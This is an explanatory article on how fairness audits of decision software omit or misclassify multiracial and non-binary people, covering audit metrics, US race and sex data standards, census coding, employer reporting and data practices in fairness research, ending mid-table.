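# Multiracial and non-binary people in fairness measurement: how categories leave them out and how they could be counted

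## Group-fairness audits and the categories they need

A group-fairness audit compares a system's outcomes or errors between demographic groups. Employers, lenders, hospitals and courts use software to rank and sort people, and auditors check whether it serves some groups worse than others. Each audit depends on a schema, the full list of categories into which a dataset or audit sorts people by race or gender. Many schemas are short, listing only Black and White, or man and woman. Multiracial people belong to, or report, more than one of the racial categories in use. Non-binary people have a gender that is not solely man or woman. A short schema often has no category that fits them, or has several that do.

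A hypothetical job applicant has one Black and one White parent, ticks both boxes where a form allows it, and identifies as neither a man nor a woman. The employer uses a program that either advances candidates to an interview or rejects them. The program has already screened 600 other people, and an auditor has summarized the results in this table (the figures are invented).

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Qualified | Qualified and advanced |
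|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 200 | 160 | 120 |
| Black | 200 | 70 | 80 | 48 |
| Man | 320 | 150 | 125 | 90 |
| Woman | 280 | 120 | 115 | 78 |

The 601st applicant could go in the Black row, the White row, both or neither, and the table includes no rule for choosing. Both gender rows are wrong for this person. If the auditor leaves the person out, the table still looks complete, because the race rows and the gender rows each add up to 600.

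### What the auditor computes

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome:

selection rate of group g = people in g who receive the favourable outcome ÷ all people in g

In the table, White applicants have a selection rate of 200/400, or 0.50, and Black applicants have a rate of 70/200, or 0.35. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, write the requirement of equal rates as P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b), where Ŷ is the program's decision (1 if favourable) and A is the person's group. This means that the chance of advancing must be the same whichever group the applicant belongs to.

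Exact equality almost never happens, so auditors usually look at a ratio. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, or of another stated reference group:

impact ratio of group g = selection rate of g ÷ selection rate of the reference group

For Black applicants this gives 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths benchmark, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact. The program therefore fails on race. It passes on gender, where women's rate of 0.43 against men's 0.47 gives a ratio of 0.91. Computer scientists use the same threshold. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, describe a relaxed form of equal selection rates that allows the ratio to fall short of 1 by a chosen amount, which researchers often set at 0.2 to match the legal rule.

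Selection rates take no account of who deserved to advance. An employer could choose carefully among White applicants and at random among Black ones and still produce equal rates, a weakness that Carey and Wu take from earlier work by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. For that reason auditors also compare errors. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the program advances. With TP for the qualified people it advances and FN for the qualified people it rejects:

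true positive rate of group g = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

true-positive-rate gap = true positive rate of group a − true positive rate of group b

The program advances 120 of 160 qualified White applicants (0.75) and 48 of 80 qualified Black applicants (0.60), a gap of 0.15. This measure depends on someone's judgement of who was qualified, and if that judgement is biased, the audit's result is biased too.

Measures of this kind can also conflict. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black people higher-risk nearly twice as often as White people. Its developer answered that the scores predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Grazioso and colleagues explain that both claims can be true, because a tool generally cannot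 have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions when groups reoffend at different recorded rates. An auditor therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters for the decision.

These numbers also cannot establish whether the employer has legally discriminated. Under EU law, a disparity may be enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer, but a court still decides whether the disadvantage counts and whether the employer can justify it. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but it does not specify how to measure it.

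### One person, one group

The usual formulas work without adjustment only if every person is in exactly one group. Grazioso and colleagues describe group fairness as a method that "partitions the population". In mathematics, a partition divides a set into subsets that do not overlap and together include every member. The group sizes therefore add up to the number of people, and the overall selection rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by size. In the example, the groups of 400 and 200 add up to the 600 applicants, and 270 of them advanced, a rate of 0.45, which equals (400/600) × 0.50 + (200/600) × 0.35.

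If the auditor counts the 601st applicant in both race rows, the groups add up to 602 for 601 people. The applicant's result also enters both the numerator and the denominator of the impact ratio, so the auditor is partly comparing a person with themselves. If the auditor counts the applicant in neither row, the groups add up to 600 and the applicant's result has no effect. In the notation above, A must take one value for each person, but for this applicant it has either two values or none. Auditors can handle this in several ways, from dropping such people to counting them twice, and the choice can change the audit's result.

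Researchers built most of the well-known fairness metrics for two groups. Carey and Wu, for example, code group membership as 0 for people who are not marginalised and 1 for those who are. When the data have more than two groups, a common shortcut is to compare one group with everybody else. Grazioso and colleagues criticise such shortcuts and give formulas for any number of groups, which score a system by the largest difference between any two of them. They also combine attributes such as race and gender to form groups such as Black women. This matters because a program can treat Black and White people equally on average, and men and women equally on average, while treating Black women much worse than anyone else.

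These formulas allow more than two groups, but each person still has exactly one value. The 601st applicant gets a group only if somebody has already added "Black and White" or "two or more races" to the race list and "non-binary" to the gender list. With three categories in each list, there are nine combined groups, and the applicant may be alone in theirs. The selection rate of a group of one is either 0 or 1, which is almost no evidence of how the program treats people like them. Even with these formulas, somebody has to decide what the categories are, and a category can record quite different things about a person.

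### What a category records

Whether a person is multiracial depends on the list of races in use. *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Identity in Federal Data* (2024), a brief from the American health-policy organisation KFF, defines race as a social and political category based mainly on physical characteristics such as skin colour, and ethnicity as a social category defined mainly by culture, language and history. Since the 1980s, US federal surveys have asked first whether a person is of Hispanic, Latino or Spanish origin, and then what the person's race is (Pew Research Center, 2025). Someone who answers "Hispanic" and "White" to these questions has one race and one ethnicity and is not multiracial. A 2024 revision of the federal standards merged the two questions, so the same person would now tick two boxes in a single list.

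Some racial and ethnic categories overlap with others far more than the rest do. KFF's analysis of a 2023 national survey, which used the older categories, found that 18% of Black people, 21% of White people, 66% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people, and 81% of American Indian and Alaska Native people also identified with another racial or ethnic group. An auditor who keeps only people with a single race and ethnicity therefore excludes about a fifth of Black applicants and most American Indian and Alaska Native applicants.

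Sex and gender are different, although forms often treat them as one. Sex refers to bodily characteristics, which a doctor or midwife usually records at birth as male or female. Gender refers to whether a person is a man, a woman or neither of these alone, as they understand themselves and live among others. Non-binary people have a sex, so they will normally answer a form that offers only "male" and "female". The record then looks complete, and an auditor who reads the column as gender will unknowingly count them as men or women. Transgender men and transgender women have a gender that differs from the sex recorded at birth, but unlike non-binary people, they have a row in a table of men and women.

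It also matters who did the classifying. Until the middle of the twentieth century, American census takers judged people's race largely by looking at them; people now report their own. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Multiracial Heritage Week* (2023) notice describes the bureau's race data as based on self-identification and a social definition of race rather than a biological or genetic one. But on the questionnaire reproduced in the U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census State Redistricting Data (Public Law 94-171) Summary File* (2021), one household member answers for everyone who lives there, so a parent may decide whether a mixed-race teenager is recorded as one race or several.

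Whether an audit should use the category people choose for themselves or the one others perceive depends on what the auditor wants to measure. An applicant may tick both Black and White, but a recruiter who sees a photograph may take them for Black and treat them accordingly. If the auditor suspects that recruiters discriminate by appearance, the perceived category is closer to the cause. To learn how people who call themselves multiracial fare, the auditor needs their own answers. Similarly, a manager may read a non-binary employee as a woman and pay them as managers pay women. The perceived gender can help the auditor understand the manager's behaviour, but it doesn't establish the employee's gender.

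### How many people this concerns

In 2020 the U.S. Census Bureau asked "What is Person 1's race?" and told people to "Mark one or more boxes AND print origins." The bureau's *2020 Census Illuminates Racial and Ethnic Composition of the Country* (2021) reports that 33.8 million people, or 10.2% of the population, had more than one race. That figure depends a good deal on how the bureau designed the question and coded the answers. Of these people, 3.1 million were White and Black, like the applicant. The multiracial share was 15.1% among children and 8.8% among adults, so employers can expect more multiracial applicants as those children reach working age.

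A newer official figure is about half as large. The U.S. Census Bureau's *United States* table of population estimates for July 2025 puts people of two or more races at 4.9% of 341.8 million, or about 16.7 million. Most of the difference comes from the categories. The 2020 form had a box for "Some Other Race", and 19.3 million of the multiracial people in that count were White and Some Other Race. For its yearly estimates, the bureau reassigns those answers to the five standard races, so millions of people counted as multiracial in the census are counted under a single race in the estimates. *MARC File* (2025), a guide to the recoded data from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, gives the example of a person who ticked Black and Some Other Race and whom the bureau counts as Black only.

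The size of a single group can shift in the same way. In 2020, 41.1 million people reported Black and no other race, while 46.9 million reported Black alone or in combination with another race. Published breakdowns often show only the people who marked one box, as GBH's *What the new census data shows about race depends on* (2021) pointed out, and sometimes pool multiracial people in a catch-all group. Counting everyone in each race they reported gives six groups that add up to about 367 million, more than the 2020 population of 331 million.

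The same census gives no number for non-binary people, because it asked for each person's sex and allowed one answer, male or female. Canada's 2021 census asked two questions. The first, "What was this person's sex at birth?", offered male and female. The second, "What is this person's gender?", offered male, female and a space to specify another gender. Statistics Canada, the national statistics office, counted 41,355 non-binary people among the nearly 30.5 million people aged 15 and over in private households, or about 0.14%. With both answers, it could also count 59,460 transgender men and women separately.

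By the 2025 estimate, 10,000 applicants drawn evenly from the US population would include about 490 multiracial people, some 90 of them Black and White. If the Canadian share held in the United States, about 14 applicants would be non-binary, and most likely none of them would be both Black and White. A separate row for multiracial applicants is often practical in a pool of that size, while a row for non-binary applicants would be based on only about 14 decisions. This difference is one reason to treat race and gender separately.

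How do people in either group end up missing from the published result when they gave a valid answer, or would have given one if asked? Should an auditor merge them with existing groups, count them in several, or report them separately?

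## Where official race and sex categories come from

An auditor can merge detailed answers into broader groups, but cannot split a broad group if the form recorded nothing finer. Suppose the employer in the example above let each of the 600 applicants tick only one race, and 30 of them have one Black and one White parent. The program advanced two of the 20 who ticked Black and one of the 10 who ticked White, so their combined selection rate is 3/30, or 0.10. The auditor still gets 0.50 for White applicants and 0.35 for Black applicants, because nothing in the file identifies these 30 people. Had the form allowed two ticks, the same decisions would have given 0.51 for people who ticked only White (199 of 390), 0.38 for people who ticked only Black (68 of 180) and 0.10 for people who ticked both.

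American employers and lenders mostly copy the categories on their forms from those they must use when reporting to the government. The race and ethnicity categories come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that coordinates federal statistics. Federal agencies must follow its standard in their own surveys and when they collect civil-rights reports from private companies. For sex and gender, agencies largely chose their own categories until a presidential order restricted their choices in January 2025.

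### From one box to several

OMB issued the original standard, Statistical Policy Directive 15, in 1977, when agencies had new civil-rights laws to enforce and needed comparable figures on housing, schools and jobs. It listed four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and a separate ethnic category for people of Hispanic origin. OMB told agencies to record anyone of mixed origins under the category that "most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community". The 601st applicant would have been recorded as Black or as White, depending on how other people saw them.

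By the 1990s a small movement wanted the government to recognise multiracial people. Starr and Pao (2024), in *The Multiracial Complication*, write that it consisted of a few thousand people and was led mostly by White women with Black husbands who wanted to identify their children with both races. Civil-rights groups at first opposed a multiracial option, fearing that it would draw people out of the existing racial categories and weaken civil-rights enforcement. Newt Gingrich and other Republicans supported the movement.

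OMB reviewed the question for four years and announced a compromise in its *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997). People could now mark one or more races, but no federal list would include "multiracial". Several groups that had campaigned for a multiracial box accepted this. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund was receptive but wanted to know how agencies would count the answers. American Indian tribal governments opposed the compromise. As KFF's figures showed, American Indians are also the group in which most people report a second race or ethnicity.

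For auditing, letting people tick several races is more useful than offering a single multiracial box. A single box would have permanently grouped a Black-and-White applicant with an Asian-and-White applicant, whereas separate ticks let an auditor pool them or keep them apart. But separate ticks also create many small groups. A list of n races has 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible combinations of two or more, which is 26 for the five races in the 1997 standard. The census has 57 combinations because Congress requires a sixth category, "Some Other Race". Axios' *America's hidden race data* cites this number from a report by the Civil Rights Project at UCLA.

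In 1997, OMB expanded its list of races from four to five by separating Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders from Asians. Native Hawaiians had argued that they made up only about 3% of the combined category, so its averages described much larger Asian groups and could not reveal discrimination against Native Hawaiians. They would make up about 60% of the new category. The same problem arises whenever an auditor pools a small group with a large one.

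A person with a Hispanic mother and a non-Hispanic father could mark two races but still had to choose between "Hispanic" and "not Hispanic". OMB declined to allow both answers because nobody had tested how that would affect the data.

### The 2024 revision

In its next revision, OMB (2024) removed that restriction by merging the two questions. The new question is "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", and respondents are told to select all that apply. The seven categories are the five races from 1997 (White, Black, Asian, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and American Indian or Alaska Native), plus "Hispanic or Latino" and "Middle Eastern or North African". Someone who ticks only "Hispanic or Latino" has given a complete answer. The old standard classed people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White. Agencies must also collect finer detail, such as Jamaican or Lebanese, unless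 they obtain an exemption.

OMB encourages agencies to present multiple answers in one or more of the following ways.

| Presentation | Where a person who ticked Black and White appears | Do the groups add up to the number of people? |
|---|---|---|
| Alone or in combination | In the Black group and in the White group | No, the sum is higher |
| Most frequent combinations | In a "Black and White" group, if the agency lists that pair | Yes |
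| Combined multiracial group | With everyone else who ticked more than one category | Yes |

An "alone or in combination" count includes each person in every category to which they belong, so the categories overlap. OMB recommends it when the aim is to capture everyone who might face a particular experience, such as discrimination. The combined multiracial group is reported as a separate category, but it is uninformative. It could include more than half of all American Indian and Alaska Native people and of all Pacific Islanders, so OMB tells agencies to use it only together with another presentation. When an agency has to pool groups that are too small to report, the label should list the categories included and not just read "other". These rules bind only federal agencies, but private auditors could easily adopt them.

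The revision also requires agencies to apply the same counting rule to all seven categories in a table. Previously, in most civil-rights reporting, a Hispanic answer overrode any race, so a Black Latina employee was counted as Hispanic and left out of the Black total.

Merging the questions makes it harder to say who is multiracial. Starr and Pao cite a large 2015 Census Bureau test in which about 70% of Hispanic respondents ticked only "Hispanic" on a combined question. The other 30% count as multiracial if Hispanic is treated as a category like the rest, but the figure is 5.5% if only combinations of the older race categories qualify. Some commenters on the draft standard also expected many Afro-Latino people to tick Hispanic alone, which would leave them out of any count of Black people. OMB kept the combined question and listed the problem as a research topic.

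### The standard in late 2026

The 2024 standard is still in effect, but much of the government has yet to apply it. OMB (2025) confirmed its validity but postponed the first deadlines. Agencies now have until March 28, 2027, to submit their plans for adopting it (OMB, 2026) and until September 2029 to change their forms. In December 2025 a White House official acknowledged that the administration might not use the new categories at all, which NPR (2025) described as the first public confirmation.

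Some agencies have already switched to the seven categories, but the Census Bureau, whose figures matter most, has not. According to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), the bureau stopped work in May on new race questions for its largest survey, the American Community Survey, and used the 2020 questions in a trial census that ended in August. An auditor in late 2026 may therefore have company data in seven categories and official comparison figures in the older ones.

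In September 2026 the administration proposed leaving race and ethnicity out of the 2030 census, although every census since 1790 has covered the topic. The proposed rule, the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), calls for a "colorblind" count for dividing seats in Congress. The rule would not conflict with the 2024 standard, which governs how agencies ask about race but does not require them to ask. At the start of November, Contreras (2026) reported in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* that the dispute was still open. The administration must send Congress a list of question topics by April 2027, and a new president could reverse the plan in 2029.

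### How coding enlarged the 2020 multiracial count

The published category may differ from the one a person ticked, even when the form is detailed. The American Community Survey put the multiracial share of the population at 3.4% in 2019, and the 2020 census put it at 10.2%. Starr and Pao argue that most of the increase came from how the Census Bureau processed the answers.

The Census Bureau made two changes in 2020. It asked people who ticked White or Black to write in their origins as well, and it used an algorithm to classify up to six of those origins. If the algorithm classified an origin under a race the person had not ticked, it added that race. As a result, some people who ticked only one race were counted as multiracial. Someone who ticked only White was counted as White and Some Other Race if they wrote "Argentina", as White and Black if they wrote "South African", and as White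 and American Indian if they listed Cherokee alongside English and German.

The bureau has not published how many people it recoded, so Starr and Pao relied on indirect evidence. They compared the American Community Survey from 2019 and 2021, before and after it adopted the new method, and used answers to a separate ancestry question as a stand-in for the origins people wrote in. The number of Hispanic people recorded as White alone fell by about two thirds, while the number recorded as White and Some Other Race grew roughly eightfold. The classification of people with ancestry in Kenya, South Africa or Zimbabwe shifted from White alone to Black and White.

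The age pattern supports the same conclusion. Between 2010 and 2020, the multiracial count rose by almost 700% among people aged 65 and over, and by much less among young people. If more multiracial births or a change in how people see themselves had caused the increase, the count should have risen fastest among young people, as it did in the decade before.

This is strong evidence that the method produced most of the increase, but it does not give a corrected figure for 2020. The new write-in spaces and the algorithm were introduced together, and some people may have ticked more boxes because the form looked different. The bureau says the changes record how people identify more fully and accurately. Starr and Pao reply that origin is not the same as identity, since people can write down a distant ancestor without thinking of themselves as mixed, and many South Africans are White.

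This affects auditors who use census figures as a benchmark. For example, an employer whose own form records exactly what people tick might have a workforce that is 3.4% multiracial. Compared with the census figure of 10.2%, the employer seems to hire a third of the multiracial people it should, but compared with the 2019 survey, it has no shortfall. The bureau's yearly population estimates avoid much of this problem by reassigning "Some Other Race" answers, although their multiracial counts probably still include people to whom the algorithm added a named race such as Black.

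Under a rule from 2000, which OMB has since rescinded, agencies enforcing civil-rights law counted people recorded as White and one minority race in the minority group. A White South African who ticked only White could therefore be recoded as multiracial and then counted as Black.

### People also change their own answers

Axios gives the example of a person with one White and one Asian parent who reports both races in one survey and only Asian in another. WISER's *Who's at Dinner*, a research institute's blog post, follows people who answered the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, more than once between 2006 and 2014. It gives two figures for the share of adults who changed their racial identity at least once, "roughly one in ten" and 15%. The rate of change varied widely by group. Among women who reported a single race, 97% of White women and 94% of Black women kept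 the same answer. Of the people who gave Hispanic as their race, only 43% did so again in the next round.

Multiracial answers also changed a great deal. In the post's main group of Black multiracial combinations, 70% of women later stopped reporting Black as one of their races. That figure is uncertain because a general survey reaches few such women, so a handful of them can change the percentage a lot. Some of the change also reflects the old two-question format, in which "Hispanic" was not on the list of races and people had to choose something else. The broad contrast between stable single-race answers and unstable multiracial ones is more believable than any individual percentage.

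An audit can miscalculate selection rates even if every answer is honest. Suppose 20 people tick Black and White when they apply and the employer hires 8 of them, a selection rate of 0.40. The personnel department then asks again, and 3 of the 8 tick only Black. An auditor who counts applicants from the application forms and hires from the personnel files will compute 5/20, or 0.25, for the Black and White group, and will add three hires to the Black group who were not counted among its applicants. The auditor can avoid this by taking both numbers from the same set of answers, preferably the ones people gave at the time of the decision.

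### What forms offer besides male and female

Information about non-binary people is usually lost earlier, on the form itself. A Black-and-White applicant who has to tick one race can still give a partly correct answer, but a non-binary applicant who has to choose between "man" and "woman" cannot. Forms differ in how many options, if any, they offer beyond these two.

| Form | Options | What it records for a non-binary person |
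|---|---|---|
| US census, 2020 | Male or female | One of the two |
| Canadian census, 2021 | Sex at birth, then gender: male, female or a written answer | Sex at birth, and non-binary as a gender |
| US Household Pulse Survey, from 2021 | Sex at birth, then male, female, transgender or none of these | Sex at birth, and often "none of these" |
| US mortgage applications | Male and female boxes, with both allowed | "Both", one of the two, or no answer |

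The Household Pulse Survey was a quick, frequent survey that the Census Bureau began during the pandemic. Its "none of these" option kept non-binary people from being counted as male or female, but it created a residual group, which pools everyone the named categories do not cover. A non-binary person who also considers themselves transgender might reasonably have chosen "transgender" instead, and would then share a category with transgender men and women. Of the forms in the table, only the Canadian census let people name a non-binary gender, which is why it could count non-binary people.

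The mortgage data are unusual because they allow a third value for sex and also record actual decisions. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, American lenders report each application, its outcome, and the applicant's race, ethnicity and sex. An applicant may tick both the male and female boxes, in which case the lender enters code 6 instead of 1 for male or 2 for female. A researcher could compare approval rates across the three codes.

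Code 6 does not reliably identify non-binary applicants. Some people given this code may have ticked both boxes by accident or filled in the form for a couple. The code also misses many non-binary people. An applicant who identifies with neither sex and leaves the boxes blank online is counted among those who declined to answer. If the same person applies face to face and declines, the lender has to record a sex based on appearance or surname. A difference in approval rates for code 6 would be a reason to investigate, but weak evidence about how lenders treat non-binary people.

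### The January 2025 executive order

On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14168, which makes it federal policy to recognise two sexes, male and female, as fixed biological categories. Under the order, agency forms that require a person's sex "shall list male or female, and shall not request gender identity". The ban on asking about gender identity matters more for measurement than the limit to two sexes, because a survey that records sex in two categories can still count non-binary people if it asks about gender separately, as Canada's census does.

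Agencies acted on it within weeks. The State Department stopped issuing passports with an X in place of M or F. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against discrimination at work, removed the X option from the form on which workers file complaints. The Bureau of Justice Statistics took gender identity out of its national survey of crime victims. The surveys mostly continued, but their newer files have a complete column for sex and no sign that gender identity was once recorded too. A list of cancelled surveys can easily miss such losses. In October 2026, dataindex.us' *Federal Data Terminations Tracker* had 375 entries for data and tools that the government had removed since January 2025, and only 38 were whole datasets.

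Court challenges had mixed results. In February 2025 a federal judge in Washington told health agencies to restore web pages and datasets they had taken down to comply with the executive order, and in July the judge ruled the removals unlawful. In the passport case, lower-court injunctions protected many applicants until November 2025, when the Supreme Court allowed the government to enforce its policy while the litigation continued. Neither decision restored a gender question to a survey. Researchers recovered old data, but they cannot go back and collect the answers people would have given while the questions were missing.

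The order applies to federal agencies, so a private employer may still offer "non-binary" on its own application form. An auditor can use those answers even if no official report has a category for them.

### Employer reports to the EEOC

The best-known of those official reports is the EEO-1. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, explains that since 1966 companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, have had to file it every year. They count the men and women in each of ten job categories by race and ethnicity. The form has seven race and ethnicity columns, including one for "two or more races", so a company fills in 10 × 7 × 2 = 140 cells. Others have borrowed its categories, including New York City for its law on audits of hiring software.

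The EEO-1 has a separate group for multiracial employees, but it doesn't show which races they reported. A Black-and-White employee and an Asian-and-White employee are in the same column, and a Hispanic employee who reports two races is in the Hispanic column instead.

The EEOC's reporting form never had a column for non-binary employees. For several years, companies could voluntarily give their numbers, by job category and race, in a comment box. This let employers avoid reporting a non-binary employee as a man or a woman, but it produced little data that anyone could analyse, because it was voluntary and free text is hard to add up across thousands of companies. The EEOC withdrew the option in 2025, citing the executive order, and starting with the reports on 2024 staff, companies have to report every employee as male or female.

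In July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to propose abolishing its employer report, along with similar reports from unions, schools and local governments. The EEOC (2026) proposal would also end the related record-keeping duties. Greene reports that the commission considers the data unnecessary for enforcing the law and too burdensome to collect, and suggests that the requirement may promote discrimination. In *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*, Grossi (2026) relays the opposing view of Paul Starr, who co-wrote the census study, that the country would lose a core dataset on about 50 million workers and with it a way to follow job segregation over time.

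The EEO-1 is limited as audit evidence because it covers employees but not rejected applicants. Its larger effect may be indirect, because having to file gives big companies a reason to ask employees about race and sex and to keep the answers. Companies must still file for now. Foley & Lardner's *EEOC Moves Forward with Proposal to End EEO-1 Reporting* (2026), a law firm's note, advises employers to keep complying until there is a final rule, and in mid-November Grossi still described the plan to end reporting as a proposal.

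## How fairness research drops or pools small groups

Researchers who develop and test fairness methods rarely collect their own data. They download public files of court records, loan applications or survey answers, so they start with the racial and gender categories that a court, lender or agency recorded. Before the analysis, they delete rows and merge labels. A group that the official form recorded can disappear as a result, and two large reviews show that small racial groups usually do.

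### Racial categories in 60 papers

Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, examined 60 papers that deal with both fairness and race from the first three years (2018 to 2020) of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a leading venue in the field. In 24 papers, race was only an example or a topic of discussion. Another 12 left the categories abstract, to be filled in by whoever applies the method. The remaining 24 named specific categories, using 14 different schemas in total.

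| Type of schema | Papers | Where a person who is Black and White could go |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White | 11 | Either group, both, or out of the data |
| White and non-White | 3 | Probably non-White, with Black and Asian people |
| Black and non-Black | 2 | Either group, depending on the rule |
| More than two races | 8 | A "mixed" or "other" group if there is one, otherwise a single race |
| Skin tone | 2 | The group that matches the person's skin |

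The numbers add up to more than 24 because four papers used several schemas. One of these reported results for seven groups, including "Mixed", then for five groups, and then for Black and White people only. The five-group version had no Asian or Hispanic category, and readers could not tell whether the paper had moved those people to "Other" or dropped them. None of the 24 papers used the exact categories of the US census.

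Only three of the 24 papers explained how they classified multiracial people. One gave them a separate group labelled "mixed", one put them in a residual group labelled "other", and one excluded them. In the other 21, the researchers did not necessarily mishandle anyone, since some data files have no multiracial label. But a reader who sees results for "Black" and "White" cannot tell whether people who are both were counted in one group, both or neither. Abdu and colleagues warn that researchers could quietly choose whichever defensible treatment makes a system look fair, but they give no example of anyone doing so.

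One person classified all the papers, and the sample covers only the early years of one conference, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. But because the conference is specifically about fairness, its authors had more reason than most to think about categories.

### The reasons researchers gave

Fifteen of the 24 papers with specific categories gave no reason for choosing them. Of all 60 papers, 13 gave some justification, and Abdu and colleagues sorted the reasons into five kinds.

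- **Relevance to the setting (5 papers).** Borradaile and colleagues, who studied Twitter users, considered their categories a simplified but reasonable reflection of racial divisions in the United States.
- **Earlier research (4 papers).** Buolamwini and Gebru took a six-point scale of skin types from dermatology, and a later paper cited theirs as a reason to use skin colour.
- **Available data (4 papers).** Rodolfa and colleagues combined race and ethnicity because the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office had recorded them that way.
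- **Technical limits (4 papers).** Kearns and colleagues used only two racial attributes, the percentages of White and Black residents in each community, to keep an exhaustive search within reach of their computers.
- **Reliability (3 papers).** Some authors preferred categories that different people would assign consistently.

Some of these reasons justify more than others. The available data fully explain why multiracial defendants are missing from a court file that records one race per person, but not why a researcher deletes Asian defendants whom the court recorded. The usual reason for deleting them is small numbers, which Borradaile and colleagues gave for merging rare groups in some of their comparisons. Small numbers are a real statistical problem, but researchers can keep the group and report how uncertain its result is.

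### What researchers did with the COMPAS data

Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, studied a larger set of 142 publications, from 2014 to mid-2021, that tested fairness methods on tabular data. They used any available code as well as the text and appendices to work out how each team had prepared its data.

Simson and colleagues' most detailed results concern COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica investigated the tool and published data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, which became one of the most popular datasets in fairness research. The dataset has six labels for race: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. Simson and colleagues found 69 publications that used it and could reconstruct how the researchers had handled race in 59 of them.

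| Treatment of the six groups | Publications | Share of 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded some groups | 38 | 64% |
| Pooled some groups | 20 | 34% |
| Kept all six | 1 | 2% |

In 53 of the 59 publications, or 90%, only two groups remained. The most common approach was to keep African-American and Caucasian defendants and delete everyone else. Other teams kept everyone but merged the smaller groups, for example by comparing African-American defendants with all other defendants. Only the one publication that used the full file kept Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups.

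If a researcher deletes Native American defendants from the data, the study provides no information about them. If the researcher instead pools them with other groups, the average mostly describes other people, as it did for Native Hawaiians before 1997, and a reader may wrongly assume that it applies to the Native American defendants.

The COMPAS figures are strong evidence of how researchers treat small racial groups, but only indirect evidence of how they treat multiracial people, because the file has no label for them. A defendant with one Black and one White parent might be recorded as African-American, Caucasian or Other. Researchers who dropped "Other" excluded the multiracial defendants recorded there, and the rest were already indistinguishable from defendants of a single race.

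### Methods built for two groups

Why would researchers reduce six groups to two when the file already has six? Simson and colleagues suspect that the methods are partly responsible. Many fairness methods change how a program learns. A typical one adds a penalty whenever the program's selection rates for two groups differ:

penalty = | selection rate of group 1 − selection rate of group 0 |

With two groups there is one difference to reduce, but with six there are 15 pairs (6 × 5 ÷ 2), and the designer has to decide whether to reduce the average difference, the largest one or something else. It is simpler to develop the method for two groups and leave the general case for later. Simson and colleagues ask authors who say they use two groups only to simplify the notation to state whether their method works for more.

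In 2019, Friedler and colleagues compared a range of fairness methods, some of which accepted only a two-valued attribute, such as "White" and "not White". For those methods, they prepared a version of each dataset that gave the privileged group the value 1 and everyone else the value 0. A Black-and-White person whose record does not simply say "White" would be coded 0, as would Black, Asian and Native American people. Anyone who later compares a new method with the older ones has a reason to prepare the data the same way, even if the new method could handle more groups.

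This technical explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. In the sample that Abdu and colleagues studied, only four papers gave a technical reason, and most gave no reason. The restriction also applies to certain methods for correcting a program but much less to auditing one, because an auditor can calculate a selection rate for each of six groups as easily as for two. Grazioso and colleagues released a free software library, FairMetrics, that compares any number of groups.

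Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that most fairness toolkits, including the widely used Fairlearn, need demographic labels from the user. These toolkits can compare only the groups in those labels, so they cannot separate out multiracial people who are already labeled as a single race.

Grazioso and colleagues also measured what merging can hide, although they merged outcomes rather than groups of people. They trained a program to sort people into three classes by income and education, and found a gap of 0.32 between men and women. When they merged two of the three classes before measuring the gap in the same results, it could fall to 0.05. This does not show how much merging racial groups would hide. Their main examples compare men with women, and students by gender and international status, but do not include race.

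### How data preparation changes the result

Simson and colleagues used another dataset, Bank Marketing, to test whether choices in data preparation affect conclusions about fairness. It describes phone calls in which a Portuguese bank tried to sell savings deposits, and the task is to predict which customers will accept. Researchers had used it in nine fairness publications and prepared it in seven different ways. Some used the longer version of the file and others the shorter one. They measured fairness by age, job or marital status, and those who used age split customers into two groups at different ages.

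Simson and colleagues prepared the data in all seven ways, trained 13 prediction models on each version, and ranked the models by accuracy and by fairness, which they measured as the largest gap in true positive rates between groups. They compared the rankings across versions using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The accuracy rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the average for the fairness rankings was only 0.04. In one trial, the second-fairest model under one preparation was the second least fair under another.

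A company that chose its model by fairness could therefore choose a very different one depending on how someone had prepared the data. But the experiment did not involve race or gender, and part of the result is unsurprising, because a model that treats age groups equally won't necessarily treat married and single people equally. The experiment shows that researchers need to report how they prepared their data, but not how much an audit would change if multiracial people were in a different group.

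Mickel trained a simple prediction model on the COMPAS data six times, each time including a different set of racial groups, and never gave the model a defendant's race. She then tested every version on all groups. This table shows four of the six versions. A false alarm is a prediction that someone would reoffend when they did not.

| Defendants in the training data | Accuracy for everyone | False alarms, Black defendants | False alarms, White defendants |
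|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 67.8% | 39.7% | 15.2% |
| Black and White | 67.9% | 41.0% | 15.6% |
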